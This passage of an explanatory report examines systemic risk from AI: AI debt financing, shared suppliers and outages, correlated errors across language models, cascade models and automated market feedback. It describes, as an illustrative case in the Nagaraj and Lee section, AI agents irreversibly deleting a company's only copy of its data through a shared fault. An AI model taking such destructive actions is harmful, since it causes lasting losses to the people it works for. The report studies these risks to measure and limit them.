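The same check applies to companies' spending on AI, because financing AI could cause harm even if the technology worked perfectly. For example, investors could lose heavily if cheaper models made expensive data centres unprofitable. The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) reports that the ECB named cheaper models as one threat to current share prices.

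In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, from November 2026, the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had so far raised American GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because most of the money goes on imports. Including extra spending by people whose shares had risen, the figure was about 0.6 percent. These estimates measure what the boom has added, and put no limit on what lenders and investors could lose if it ended, or on what they would do next. An exposure argument that treated 0.6 percent as the most the economy could lose would leave out those losses and reactions, and imply that an AI bust would be hardly noticeable in a normal year's growth.

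A partial test came in the autumn. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an American index with many technology companies, fell 5.5 percent to 24,315, about 12 percent below its October record, The Next Web reported. According to Reuters, investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' success in the midterm elections would slow construction. Chip makers did worse, with the main index of their shares losing a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. After another bad day on 4 December, the Nasdaq closed at 24,187, Xinhua reported, slightly below its level after the 5 November fall.

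A fall of this size is much smaller than the dot-com crash. We can't yet tell much about leverage from it, because shareholders bear the first losses and lenders lose money only if borrowers can't pay.

### Who holds the debt

Borrowing for AI has grown quickly. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, summarises the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* of 13 November. By October, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt in 2026 for advanced computing, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Such borrowing made up about 31 percent of bonds from non-financial companies with good credit ratings, up from less than 6 percent. Outstanding public debt of this kind exceeded $1.1 trillion. Private lenders have also made large loans, which makes the total hard to measure.

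Most of the borrowers are large technology companies with good credit ratings, and their strong cash flow has let them pay for part of the building themselves. That is an important difference from subprime borrowers. The lenders are more varied:

- Bond investors hold the publicly traded debt. Some are in Europe, because American technology companies now also borrow in euros. Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026) identifies these bonds as a direct route by which a fall in AI valuations could hurt euro area investors.
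- Private credit funds, which raise money from investors and lend it to companies without going through a bank, have financed part of the growth of American AI companies. In May the ECB warned that Europe's financial system could be at risk if its exposure to such lenders in North America increased, as Ara (2026) reported.
- Banks lend to the technology companies, to data-centre developers and to private credit funds. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports the Fed's figure for the largest American banks, which also includes lending to utilities involved in financing advanced computing.

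The technology companies have also made commitments that do not count as debt. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports that the leases, contracts and guarantees of seven companies have grown faster than their debt. These commitments total $3 trillion, nearly four times the roughly $800 billion of debt on the balance sheets of the same number of technology companies. In *How to Read an AI Headline*, the advisory firm Cape Fear Advisors (2026) rebuilt the total from company filings. The $3 trillion is the most the companies could have to pay, over many years and with no discount for the delay. Most of it is for their own future leases and orders, and only about 4 percent is guarantees for other companies.

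The leases partly protect lenders. A technology company that has promised to rent a data centre for years owes the rent even if it no longer needs the building, so the developer can keep repaying its bank. The loss then falls on the technology company's shareholders, most of whom have probably not borrowed to buy their shares. In 2007, by contrast, the losses in Citigroup's vehicles fell back on the bank, which had little capital.

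The guarantees are more worrying than their size suggests, because they would fall due at a bad time. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has guaranteed up to $105 billion at a data-centre site in Ohio and would have to pay if certain tenants became insolvent or failed to pay. Tenants are most likely to fail when demand for AI is weak, when Nvidia would also be selling fewer chips. According to 樊, chip makers also guarantee the resale value of their chips so that AI companies can borrow against them. If several of those companies failed together, lenders would be trying to sell used chips when the obvious buyers, other AI companies, were short of money.

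### What the central banks concluded

Both central banks took the risk seriously in November. *美联储金融稳定报告预警AI相关风险* (赵, 2026) reports that 87 percent of the market participants and other contacts the Fed surveyed named AI as a risk to American financial stability over the next 12 to 18 months, up from 50 percent in May. This figure measures how many people are worried, not how much they expect anyone to lose. Some of them meant AI-driven cyberattacks, so it doesn't only reflect concern about investment. The ECB compared the AI boom to the dot-com bubble, according to Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026). On debt, it was particularly concerned that a change in sentiment could spread losses beyond the stock market.

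The Fed, however, described American banks as sound, with capital close to record levels, though they still had large unrealised losses on fixed-rate assets. The ECB sees little direct AI exposure at euro area banks and also judged them to have ample cash, spare capital and good profits.

The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure, but this is the amount at stake, not the expected loss, and much of it is to profitable technology companies and utilities. If banks lost 5 percent of it, they would lose about $50 billion. American banks together earned more than $250 billion in 2024, so they could cover such a loss with a few months' profit, without touching their capital. A loss of about a quarter of the exposure would use up a year's profit.

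The weaker points are outside the banks. According to 樊, the Fed found hedge funds' leverage at its highest since the data began in 2013, concentrated in a small number of funds. Some private credit funds were limiting how much money investors could withdraw. These limits keep a fund from having to sell its loans in a hurry, but they can also prompt investors in other funds to withdraw while they still can. The ECB warned that rising leverage and withdrawals could leave investment funds short of cash, and banks have lent to many such funds.

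A rough calculation shows how much depends on who owns the debt. Suppose lenders lost 20 percent of the $1.1 trillion of public AI debt, which would be severe for borrowers with such good credit ratings. The loss would be $220 billion, slightly more than Greenlaw and colleagues expected leveraged institutions to lose on mortgages, though the American economy is now about twice as large in dollars. Assume that leveraged owners keep their leverage at 10 and raise no new capital.

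| Share of the debt that leveraged owners hold | Their loss | How far they would have to shrink |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $22 billion | $220 billion |
| 50% | $110 billion | $1.1 trillion |

The first case would be an expensive mistake for bond investors, while the second would resemble the start of 2008, before any runs. The published figures don't show which case is closer to the truth, because they break down the debt by borrower in much more detail than by owner. Strong banks and large corporate borrowers with plenty of cash make the first case more likely.

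Even then, the average could hide one owner with far too much debt. In 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management lost less than $5 billion, but it had borrowed so heavily from the big investment banks that they cut their own balance sheets sharply. To find a similar fund, a supervisor would need to know which funds hold AI debt, how much they have borrowed against it, and how soon their creditors can demand repayment.

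## Checking how many users depend on the same models and suppliers

When one bank loses money, other banks can usually lend to it or buy what it has to sell. If a fault in an AI model they all use costs them money on the same day, none of them can help the others. Economists call such a fault a common shock. An analyst therefore has to find out how many users a single fault would hit, as well as how much each would lose.

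### What a shared cause changes

If 100 firms each have a 1 percent chance of a serious AI failure in any month, an average of one firm fails per month, whether the failures are independent or all come from one shared supplier. When failures are independent, most months have zero to three, and it is practically impossible for all 100 firms to fail in the same month. With a shared supplier, no firm fails in 99 months out of 100, and every firm fails in the remaining month.

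When total damage is simply proportional to the number of failures, this difference has no effect on the average. It matters when damage grows faster than the count. Suppose damage grows with the square of the number of firms that fail in the same month. Independent failures then cause an expected damage of 1.99, and failures that always come together cause 0.01 × 100², or 100. For cases in between, let ρ be the correlation between the failures of any two firms:

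expected damage = 1.99 + 98.01 × ρ

At a correlation of only 0.1, expected damage is nearly 12, six times the independent figure.

Squaring the number of failures is an assumption, but there are good reasons to expect damage to grow faster than that number. Shops can switch to another payment company if one goes down, but they can take only cash if all of them do. Firms that fail at the same time also compete for the same repair technicians, temporary staff and emergency loans. This growth has a limit, because further failures in an industry add no damage once the whole industry has stopped.

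A shared cause of failure sometimes reduces the damage. A factory that needs parts from ten suppliers, each down 1 percent of the time, stops 9.6 percent of the time if the suppliers fail independently but only 1 percent of the time if they always fail together. So correlated failures do the most harm among firms that could otherwise stand in for one another, such as rival banks or hospitals in the same city.

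### The CrowdStrike and Amazon outages

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update, and the Windows computers that installed it crashed and could not restart. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1 percent of those running Windows. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Parametrix, an insurance firm that specialises in outages, estimated that the largest American companies, the Fortune 500 excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion. It expected insurance to cover 10 to 20 percent of that. Estimates of worldwide losses start at about $10 billion but are much rougher.

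The American economy produced about $80 billion a day in 2024. Judging by the share of machines affected, a one-day failure would cost 1 percent of that, or $0.8 billion, but the Fortune 500 alone lost $5.4 billion in the CrowdStrike outage, nearly seven times as much. Most of the gap probably arises because the number of machines is a bad measure of exposure. CrowdStrike sells mainly to large organisations, and Parametrix found that the outage disrupted about a quarter of the Fortune 500. Many of the machines also ran check-in desks and hospital records, which matter more than the average home computer. The outage therefore shows how a small share can mislead, although the $5.4 billion loss was less than 0.02 percent of a year's American output and not an economic catastrophe.

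On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud-computing company, caused trouble for thousands of companies for up to about 15 hours. The fault was in the system that manages internet addresses for one of AWS's databases, and it disabled services in northern Virginia.

| | CrowdStrike, July 2024 | AWS, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share touched | under 1% of Windows machines | one region of a company with about 30% of the cloud market |
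| Estimated direct loss | $5.4 billion (Fortune 500 only) | $0.5–0.65 billion (American companies) |
| Estimated insured loss | $0.5–1.1 billion | $0.04–0.58 billion |

The direct losses are Parametrix's estimates, and the insured loss for AWS is from the risk-modelling firm CyberCube. The CrowdStrike outage was the larger disaster, although market share would have suggested AWS. The difference is probably due to how the repairs worked. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, note that each machine in the CrowdStrike outage needed manual intervention. Amazon's engineers could fix the fault centrally, and most customers' services then came back without anyone visiting a computer. For a common shock, the time it takes to repair everyone's systems can matter more than the number of users hit.

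ChatGPT was unreliable for much of 10 June 2025 after a routine update disconnected many of OpenAI's servers from the network. On 18 November 2025, a faulty file at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large part of the web, made the ChatGPT and Claude websites hard to reach for several hours. A firm that kept Claude as a backup for ChatGPT could have lost access to both. An analyst who counts suppliers therefore has to include the clouds and networks that AI companies rely on.

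### When different models make the same mistake

Companies that share no supplier can still fail together if their models have learned the same errors. Hacker and colleagues treat this as a distinct level of systemic risk, in which institutions whose models are built on similar data or designs react the same way under stress.

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed this worry in 2021 as algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers use the same algorithm. Suppose two firms hire from the same pool of applicants, one after the other. Each can rank the applicants with a shared algorithm or rely on its own recruiter, who is slightly less accurate. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. If both use recruiters, the second firm gets its own recruiter's first choice, unless the first firm has already hired that person. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed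 that each firm can be better off choosing the algorithm whatever the other does, but that the two firms can together hire worse people than if both had used recruiters, even when the algorithm works as intended. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes the cause as correlated failures that noisy but independent evaluators would avoid.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test so far of whether today's models share errors. They looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer.

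| Set of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even when their makers and designs differed. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9 percent of the time when both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

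Random guessing is a low baseline, however, because many questions have one tempting wrong answer that two strangers might both choose. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used other models to measure how tempting each wrong answer was. They tested 38 models on ten sets of questions, five times per question, and scored agreement so that 0 means no more than expected and 1 is the maximum. They also measured how alike two models' writing was by how much better their answers compressed together than apart. The average agreement score was 0.167 for the most alike pairs and 0.086 for the least alike. Shared errors remain after this fairer correction, though they look much smaller, and choosing a second model that writes differently from the first may roughly halve them.

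Two chatbots that give different-sounding advice may still go wrong on the same questions, so it would be easy to choose the wrong second model. When Tieman and Markou sorted the pairs of models by how similar their answers were in meaning, the score fell only from 0.141 for the most similar pairs to 0.139 for the least similar.

### How much protection several models give

A common precaution is to ask several models and take the majority answer. If 15 models were each right 80 percent of the time and erred independently, a majority would be right more than 99 percent of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions. But the models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong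 option 87 percent of the time on average, so they often outvoted the correct ones.

Several copies of one model help even less. If n forecasters have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between AI agents running on the same model, which makes ten agents worth about 1.4. A simulated prediction market of ten such agents was right 67.6 percent of the time, no better than one agent alone, at 70.2 percent.

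*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) summarises a similar result for software. Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than chance would predict. Combining five programs by majority vote gave less than half the improvement expected if their errors had been independent.

People's errors are also correlated. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers write separate programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. A fair test of AI therefore compares its shared errors with those of the people it replaces, but few studies do this. One exception is *Strategic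 Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which compared people and language models in coordination games. When players had no reason to match each other's choices, the models' choices were substantially more alike than the people's.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about future events. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because when an event that everyone rightly considered unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. The high figures are consistent with shared training data, which the paper suggests as a cause, but measuring how much of the correlation AI adds would require a comparison with human forecasters.

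The evidence also conflicts on whether better models will make the problem worse. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models share more errors, but *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that stronger models' errors overlapped less with those of other models. It attributes this to strong models avoiding the simple errors that weaker ones share. In programming, at least, progress might reduce the overlap in errors between different companies' models, while each model keeps repeating its own mistakes.

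### Where diversity survives

Even when models give similar answers, the people who use them may still produce different work. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) examined 61,565 programs published for 285 contests on Kaggle, where competitors build models to make predictions from data. Between 2019 and mid-2026, the programs became more alike in details such as variable names. By May 2026, 92 percent of those that set a starting number for their random choices used 42. But the contestants' overall approaches stayed as varied as before. Burtch explains that people still choose the method themselves and leave the details to the AI.

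This is encouraging, because a fault in a shared detail is usually less serious than a fault in everyone's method. However, contestants have an unusually strong reason to differ, since copying others does not win prizes. Someone doing routine office work may let the AI choose the method as well. Burtch also found that in contests with more uniform entries, performance dropped more when the organisers tested the entries on hidden data. This is only an association, but it is what one would expect if similar programs shared a weakness that the public data did not reveal.

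Hedden and Raghavan (2026), one of whom helped found the theory, make a more fundamental criticism in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. They warn against relying on the comparison with agriculture, where a single crop can fail completely, and doubt that monoculture makes it more likely that some people are shut out everywhere. The hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues shows why this is hard to settle. They had 20 models rank real CVs and assumed that each employer interviews the top quarter of its ranking. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, almost every applicant would get an interview somewhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent of applicants got none, and if all used the same model, 75 percent would get none.

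Interviews don't always lead to jobs, however. When Kim and colleagues let each employer hire one person, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better if all employers used the same model, because the favoured applicants could choose from many offers. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Applying to 30 employers instead of one made someone about twice as likely to find a job when all employers used the same model, compared with about seven times as likely when employers chose at random. If the number of jobs is fixed, a shared model mostly changes who gets them. That may be unfair to the people it underrates, but it doesn't reduce output on the scale of an outage.

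### Why more users do not dilute a shared fault

Insurers and banks rely on pooling many small risks that seldom go wrong together. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) shows where pooling stops working for AI agents, which are systems that take actions as well as give answers. Nagaraj and Lee work at the Federal Reserve but wrote the paper in a personal capacity. They consider a large group of agents built on one foundation model, a general-purpose model on which many separate products run.

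Each agent causes a small average harm μ through its own random errors. There is also a probability p of a common shock, such as a bad update to the model, which adds a harm of M to every agent at once. To describe bad outcomes, Nagaraj and Lee use expected shortfall, the average harm per agent in the worst few percent of cases. As the number of agents grows, the random errors average out, and expected shortfall approaches

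M × p ÷ (share of cases counted as worst) + μ

In their example, a common shock adds harm of M = 1 with probability p = 3 percent, and the average harm without it is μ = 0.15. The worst cases are the 5 percent with the most harm. The common shock occurs in three fifths of those cases, so the average harm in them is 0.6 + 0.15, or 0.75. The average over all cases is 0.03 + 0.15, or 0.18. A simulation with 2,048 agents gave 0.752 for the worst cases. Adding more agents cannot bring that average below 0.75, whereas without the common shock it would fall towards 0.15.

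Adding more models helps, provided they fail independently. The figures below are for the same example, but with agents divided equally among several models, each with its own 3 percent chance of a shock.

| Independent models | Average harm | Average harm in the worst 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.32 |

Using two models instead of one helps surprisingly little. A shock to one model now hits only half the agents, but shocks to either model are still common enough to make up the worst 5 percent of cases. The benefit is even smaller if the models share errors. Nagaraj and Lee add that agents on entirely different models can come to share a risk by reacting to one another.

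They also consider harm that nobody can undo, such as deleting a company's only copy of its data. Detecting this harm afterwards does not lower the minimum. In their formula, only preventing the action or reducing the fraction of agents that the shock can reach lowers it. Halving that fraction has the same effect as halving the chance that the shock triggers the action beyond its normal rate.

The result is correct, but much of it follows directly from assuming a common shock, and it gives little information about how likely one is. Nagaraj and Lee stress that all their numbers are illustrative, and that an operator may have seen one such event or none, so the most important probability, p, is also the hardest to estimate. If p were 0.1 percent, harm in the worst 5 percent of cases would average just 0.17. The formula is most useful for testing how a conclusion changes with p, since no one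 has a reliable value for it.

### How concentrated the suppliers are

Companies' spending on language models is heavily concentrated. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40 percent of it, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. Dividing 1 by the sum of the squared shares, a measure economists often use, gives about 3.6, so the market is about as concentrated as one with three or four equal suppliers. These shares are a year old and have changed quickly. Menlo estimated that OpenAI had half of the market in 2023. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had a little over 60 percent of the cloud computing market in late 2025, and both OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from more than one of them.

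A supplier's share of the market differs from its share of the economy. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) cites a November 2024 survey of British financial firms in which about three quarters used AI, but only about a sixth of the uses involved foundation models. If one company had supplied 40 percent of those, a fault in its models would have reached about 7 percent of all AI uses in the sector. The figure is surely higher now, but the calculation shows how much the share of firms that use AI can overstate the reach of a common shock.

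Shelby also points out that monitoring built to detect outages would miss a supplier's update that made the model slightly less accurate, and that no single firm can see how many others depend on the same model.

Cecchetti and colleagues wrote their report for the scientific advisers of the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches for threats to the financial system as a whole. They list five sources of financial crises, including borrowing and shared exposure to the same risk, and judge that the concentration of AI suppliers and the similarity of their models each add to four of the five. For example, banks with similar models might sell the same assets in response to the same news. The report doesn't estimate how large these effects would be, so the count doesn't measure how likely a crisis is.

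According to the report, the problem is not new. Four companies already sold more than half of the software that financial firms use to manage risk, and risk managers everywhere learn from the same textbooks. AI will make risk management more uniform only if it replaces methods that vary more than AI systems do.

### Whether a few strong suppliers are safer

A large supplier can afford specialists, spare equipment and constant monitoring that a dentist's practice can't, and its repairs benefit all its customers. If it fails much less often than the customers' own systems would, sharing it may reduce the total damage, even though each failure affects all of them at once.

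How much more reliable the supplier has to be depends on how fast damage grows. In the example of 100 firms whose own systems each fail 1 percent of the time, a shared supplier does less expected damage only if it fails less often than this:

| How damage grows with the number of firms that fail together | Highest acceptable failure rate | How much more reliable than a firm's own system |
|---|---|---|
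| In proportion | 1% | no more reliable |
| With the power 1.5 | 0.14% | 7 times |
| With the square | 0.02% | 50 times |

For comparison, a supplier with a single 15-hour outage in a year is down 0.17 percent of the time, about a sixth as much as systems that are down 1 percent of the time. That is clearly reliable enough if damage is proportional, close to the limit if damage grows with the power 1.5, and far from reliable enough if it grows with the square.

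The large supplier compares better if the separate systems share weaknesses too. Small firms that run their own computers often use the same unpatched software, and one group of criminals can attack them all in the same week. If the correlation between their failures were 0.1, a shared supplier would have to be only about 8.5 times as reliable under the square rule. But a large supplier is a more valuable target, since one break-in, like the one at KARTE, can expose thousands of customers.

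A supplier can avoid much of the choice between strength and variety by changing only part of its system at a time. CrowdStrike sent its faulty file to all customers at once, and afterwards said it would release such files in stages. If a supplier tries each update on 1 percent of its customers and waits a day, a fault that crashes machines will affect only that 1 percent. In Nagaraj and Lee's formula, this reduces the fraction of agents that a shock can reach, and no one has to change supplier.

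Staged updates work only for faults that are new and show up quickly. An error that a model learned in training is already in every copy, and if rival models learned it from the same data, switching suppliers will not remove it either. A firm can guard against such errors by testing the models it might use on its own past cases and counting how often they are wrong on the same ones. *Monoculture Robust Learning* notes that many equally accurate models disagree about individual cases. A firm can therefore often find an equally accurate backup that makes different errors.

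## Checking whether losses cause further losses

A firm that loses money may pay its suppliers late, and they may then lose money too. So once an analyst knows the direct loss, the next step is to estimate how much further loss it causes. The feedback ratio, r, is the further loss that each unit of loss causes in the next round. If r is 0.5, a loss of €100 million causes another €50 million, which causes another €25 million, and so on.

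### The multiplier

If the first loss is L and r stays the same,

total loss = L + rL + r²L + r³L + …

Multiplying this sum by r gives the same sum without its first term. Subtracting one from the other leaves only L, so total loss × (1 − r) = L, and

total loss = L ÷ (1 − r)

If losses spread in no other way, the amplification factor is therefore 1 ÷ (1 − r). The formula works only when r is below 1. At 1, every round of losses is as large as the one before, and above 1 the rounds grow. In both cases, losses continue until there are no more firms, deposits or whatever else they affect. The table counts the original loss as the first round.

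| r | Factor after ten rounds | Final factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 8.0 | 20 |
| 1.05 | 12.6 | no limit until the process runs out of units |

After ten rounds, it would be hard to tell from the damage whether r was 0.95 or 1.05, although the losses will stop by themselves only if r is 0.95.

Small errors in r matter little when r is low, but much more when r is close to 1. An analyst who uses 0.5 when the true value is 0.54 gets a factor of 2 instead of 2.2, while one who uses 0.9 when the true value is 0.99 gets 10 instead of 100. That tenfold error is larger than the roughly sevenfold spread among recent survey figures for firms using AI. Using an average value of r understates the expected factor. If r is equally likely to be 0.90 or 0.98, the factor is equally likely to be 10 or 50, so its expected value is 30, but the average r of 0.94 gives only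 17.

In practice r also changes from one round to the next. The indebted lender lost 1, had to sell assets, and lost another 0.8 because its own sale pushed prices down. Its r in that round was 0.8, which suggests a total loss of 5. But the lender owns less after each sale, so if prices keep falling in proportion to what it sells, r drops to 0.64 in the next round and 0.54 in the one after, and the total loss is about 2.8. Reserves can instead make r rise. A firm with some spare cash absorbs the first few losses without passing anything on, then passes on a lot at once when the cash runs out.

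### Why most cascades are small and a few are enormous

Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, worked out what happens when everyone has a breaking point of this kind. In the model, people adopt a choice once a large enough fraction of their neighbours have, and Watts notes that the same model covers failures in power grids and organisations. Suppose each firm fails if it loses at least 18 percent of its trading partners. A firm with five partners then fails if one of them does, because it has lost 20 percent of them, while a firm with six survives because it has lost only 17 percent.

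Watts calls firms that a single failure can bring down vulnerable. A small shock spreads at first only through them, and this gives a value for r. Follow a link from a failed firm to one of its partners. The partner is more likely to be a firm with many links, simply because such firms are at the end of more links. If it is vulnerable and has k links, it fails and passes the trouble on through the other k − 1. Averaging over all firms gives

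r = [sum over k of k × (k − 1) × wₖ × pₖ] ÷ z

where pₖ is the fraction of firms with k links, wₖ is the fraction of those that are vulnerable, and z is the average number of links. Watts's condition for very large cascades is that this ratio exceeds 1. For links placed at random and a breaking point of 18 percent, it works out as follows.

| Average number of links | r |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
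| 1 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 1.94 |
| 5 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 0.34 |

Adding links first makes the network more dangerous, because failures have more paths to spread along, and then safer, because each firm depends less on any one partner. The most misleading networks are those near the upper limit on links, beyond which large cascades no longer occur. Most of their firms have too many partners for one failure to bring them down, so nearly every cascade stops immediately. Very occasionally, a failure hits a connected group of vulnerable firms and the whole group fails. Sturdier firms then have several failed partners each, so they fail too. Watts simulated 1,000 cascades, each starting with one failure, in a network of 1,000 firms with 6.14 links on average. One spread to practically the entire network, and the rest stayed small.

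The formula gives an r of only 0.85 for that network. Watts attributes the mismatch to the network's limited size, since the formula is exact only for an infinite network. The mismatch is still a good reason not to treat a value slightly below 1 as safe.

In sparse networks, with about one link per firm, cascades come in all sizes, and the best-connected firms are much more likely than others to start a large one. In dense networks, an ordinary firm is about as likely as a well-connected one to start a large cascade, so watching only the biggest firms would miss most of the danger.

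A long record of small, contained AI failures is therefore weaker evidence of stability than it seems. It is still some evidence, because a stable network would produce the same record. Watts's model also simplifies by assuming that links are random, firms never recover, and every partner counts equally. *On Watts' Cascade Model with Random Link Weights* (Hurd and Gleeson, 2012) drops the last assumption so that the model can describe banks, which lend each other very different amounts.

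### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented case of automated systems reacting to one another happened on the American stock market in 2010. Staff of the two market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published their account that September. Traders were already nervous about bad economic news from Europe, and buyers were becoming scarce. According to *Crash Cart*, by CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010), one firm then used an algorithm to sell 75,000 E-Mini futures contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index. The contracts were worth more than $4 billion.

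The firm had told its algorithm to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarises what the regulators found next:

1. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them again.
2. Between 2:41 and 2:44 in the afternoon, the combined selling pushed the futures down about 3 percent. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which carried the fall into the stock market.
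3. In 14 seconds after 2:45, high-frequency traders passed more than 27,000 contracts back and forth, about half of all trading, but added only about 200 to what they held.
4. The exchange's system paused futures trading for five seconds. Prices steadied, and then began to rise.

The Dow Jones index of large companies fell nearly 1,000 points, then recovered to close 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). Some individual shares briefly traded for a cent. By about three o'clock, most prices were back near their earlier levels.

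The sales rule created a feedback loop. Traders passing contracts back and forth raised the trading volume, and the algorithm sold faster when volume rose. If each contract it sold changed hands 11 times within a minute, it would sell 0.09 × 11, or about one more contract, in the next minute. The order was fixed at 75,000 contracts, so the loop couldn't increase the total sold, but it could speed up the selling, which mattered when there were few buyers.

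Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some people in the business found the regulators' explanation unconvincing, and CME, which runs the futures exchange, pointed out that the order was only 1.3 percent of the day's E-Mini trading. This argument from exposure is weak, because the same order could be harmless on a calm morning and harmful when buyers had left. A better reason for doubt came in 2015, when American authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with helping to cause the crash by placing large orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year. The regulators' report had not mentioned him, which makes its account of what started the fall less reliable than its account of how the fall spread.

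The amplification factor depends heavily on when it is measured. At 2:45 the fall was enormous compared with the order that seems to have set it off. An hour later prices had mostly recovered, but people who had sold at the bottom still had their losses. The programs involved followed simple rules. More capable AI could either notice that a price made no sense or react to it even faster.

### AI investors in a simulated fund

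*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, published by the ECB in May 2026) describes experiments in which several AI agents invested in a simulated mutual fund. Each agent decided by itself whether to keep its shares or redeem them for cash. Each had a reason to leave before the others, because if too many redeemed, the fund would fail and those who stayed would get nothing. The researchers varied the fundamentals, meaning the underlying health of the economy, which determined how likely the fund's investments were to pay out.

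In economic theory, a fund's fundamentals fall into three ranges. When they are very weak, the fund fails whatever investors do. When they are strong enough, it survives even if everybody redeems, so nobody has a reason to redeem. In between, the fund can either survive or fail, because each investor does best by doing what the others do.

| Fundamentals | Q-learning agents | Language models |
|---|---|---|
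| Strong | all redeem | none redeem |
| Intermediate | act together | split, and hard to predict |

Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning in which a program tries actions and keeps a running score of how well each has paid. It produced panics because of what psychologists call the hot stove effect. To illustrate with payoffs that are not the experiment's, suppose that redeeming always pays 1, while staying pays 1.2 in 19 cases out of 20 and nothing in the other. Staying is better on average, at 1.14. But if a program moves its score halfway towards each new result, a single failure cuts the score for staying from 1.2 to 0.6. The program then redeems, so it seldom gets the new results that would raise its score for staying. When every investor behaves this way, they all leave a sound fund and end up worse off.

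The language models reasoned from a written description instead, so past failures did not make them more cautious. They had trouble predicting what the others would do. Anand and colleagues examined the models' written reasoning and found that, in the intermediate range, identical models with identical instructions made different predictions about one another. When each model received its own slightly inaccurate information about the fundamentals, their predictions became more similar and they acted alike. The Q-learning agents did not respond to the same information.

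So r can depend on how the agents work, even when the market and the share of AI investors stay the same. The experiment compares two kinds of AI with each other and with theory, but not with people, who also pull their money out of sound funds. It is also unclear which kind is closer to the systems that firms use. Trading firms commonly use reinforcement learning, but they can test a program on past crises before letting it trade. Language models that act alike are easier to predict, but they can all withdraw together if their information is bad.

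### When adoption, similarity and feedback are all high

A model from April 2026 gives r a formula for AI in financial markets. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, a paper that shares its main title with the report by Cecchetti and colleagues, write it as

r = φ × ρ × β ÷ λ′

Here φ is the share of investors using AI, ρ is how similar their signals are, β is how strongly prices affect the real value the AI predicts, and λ′ is how far trades move the price. For example, a forecast that a company's shares will fall can make them fall, and the company can lose real value if it then has trouble raising money. AI systems later learn from data that include the results of their own predictions.

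The model multiplies the three numbers to get r, so all of them have to be high for r to be high. If investors' systems are all alike but prices have no effect on real value, r is zero. Prices may then swing too much, but the losses don't cause further losses. Meng and Chen accept that AI can make prices more accurate at moderate adoption or with varied systems.

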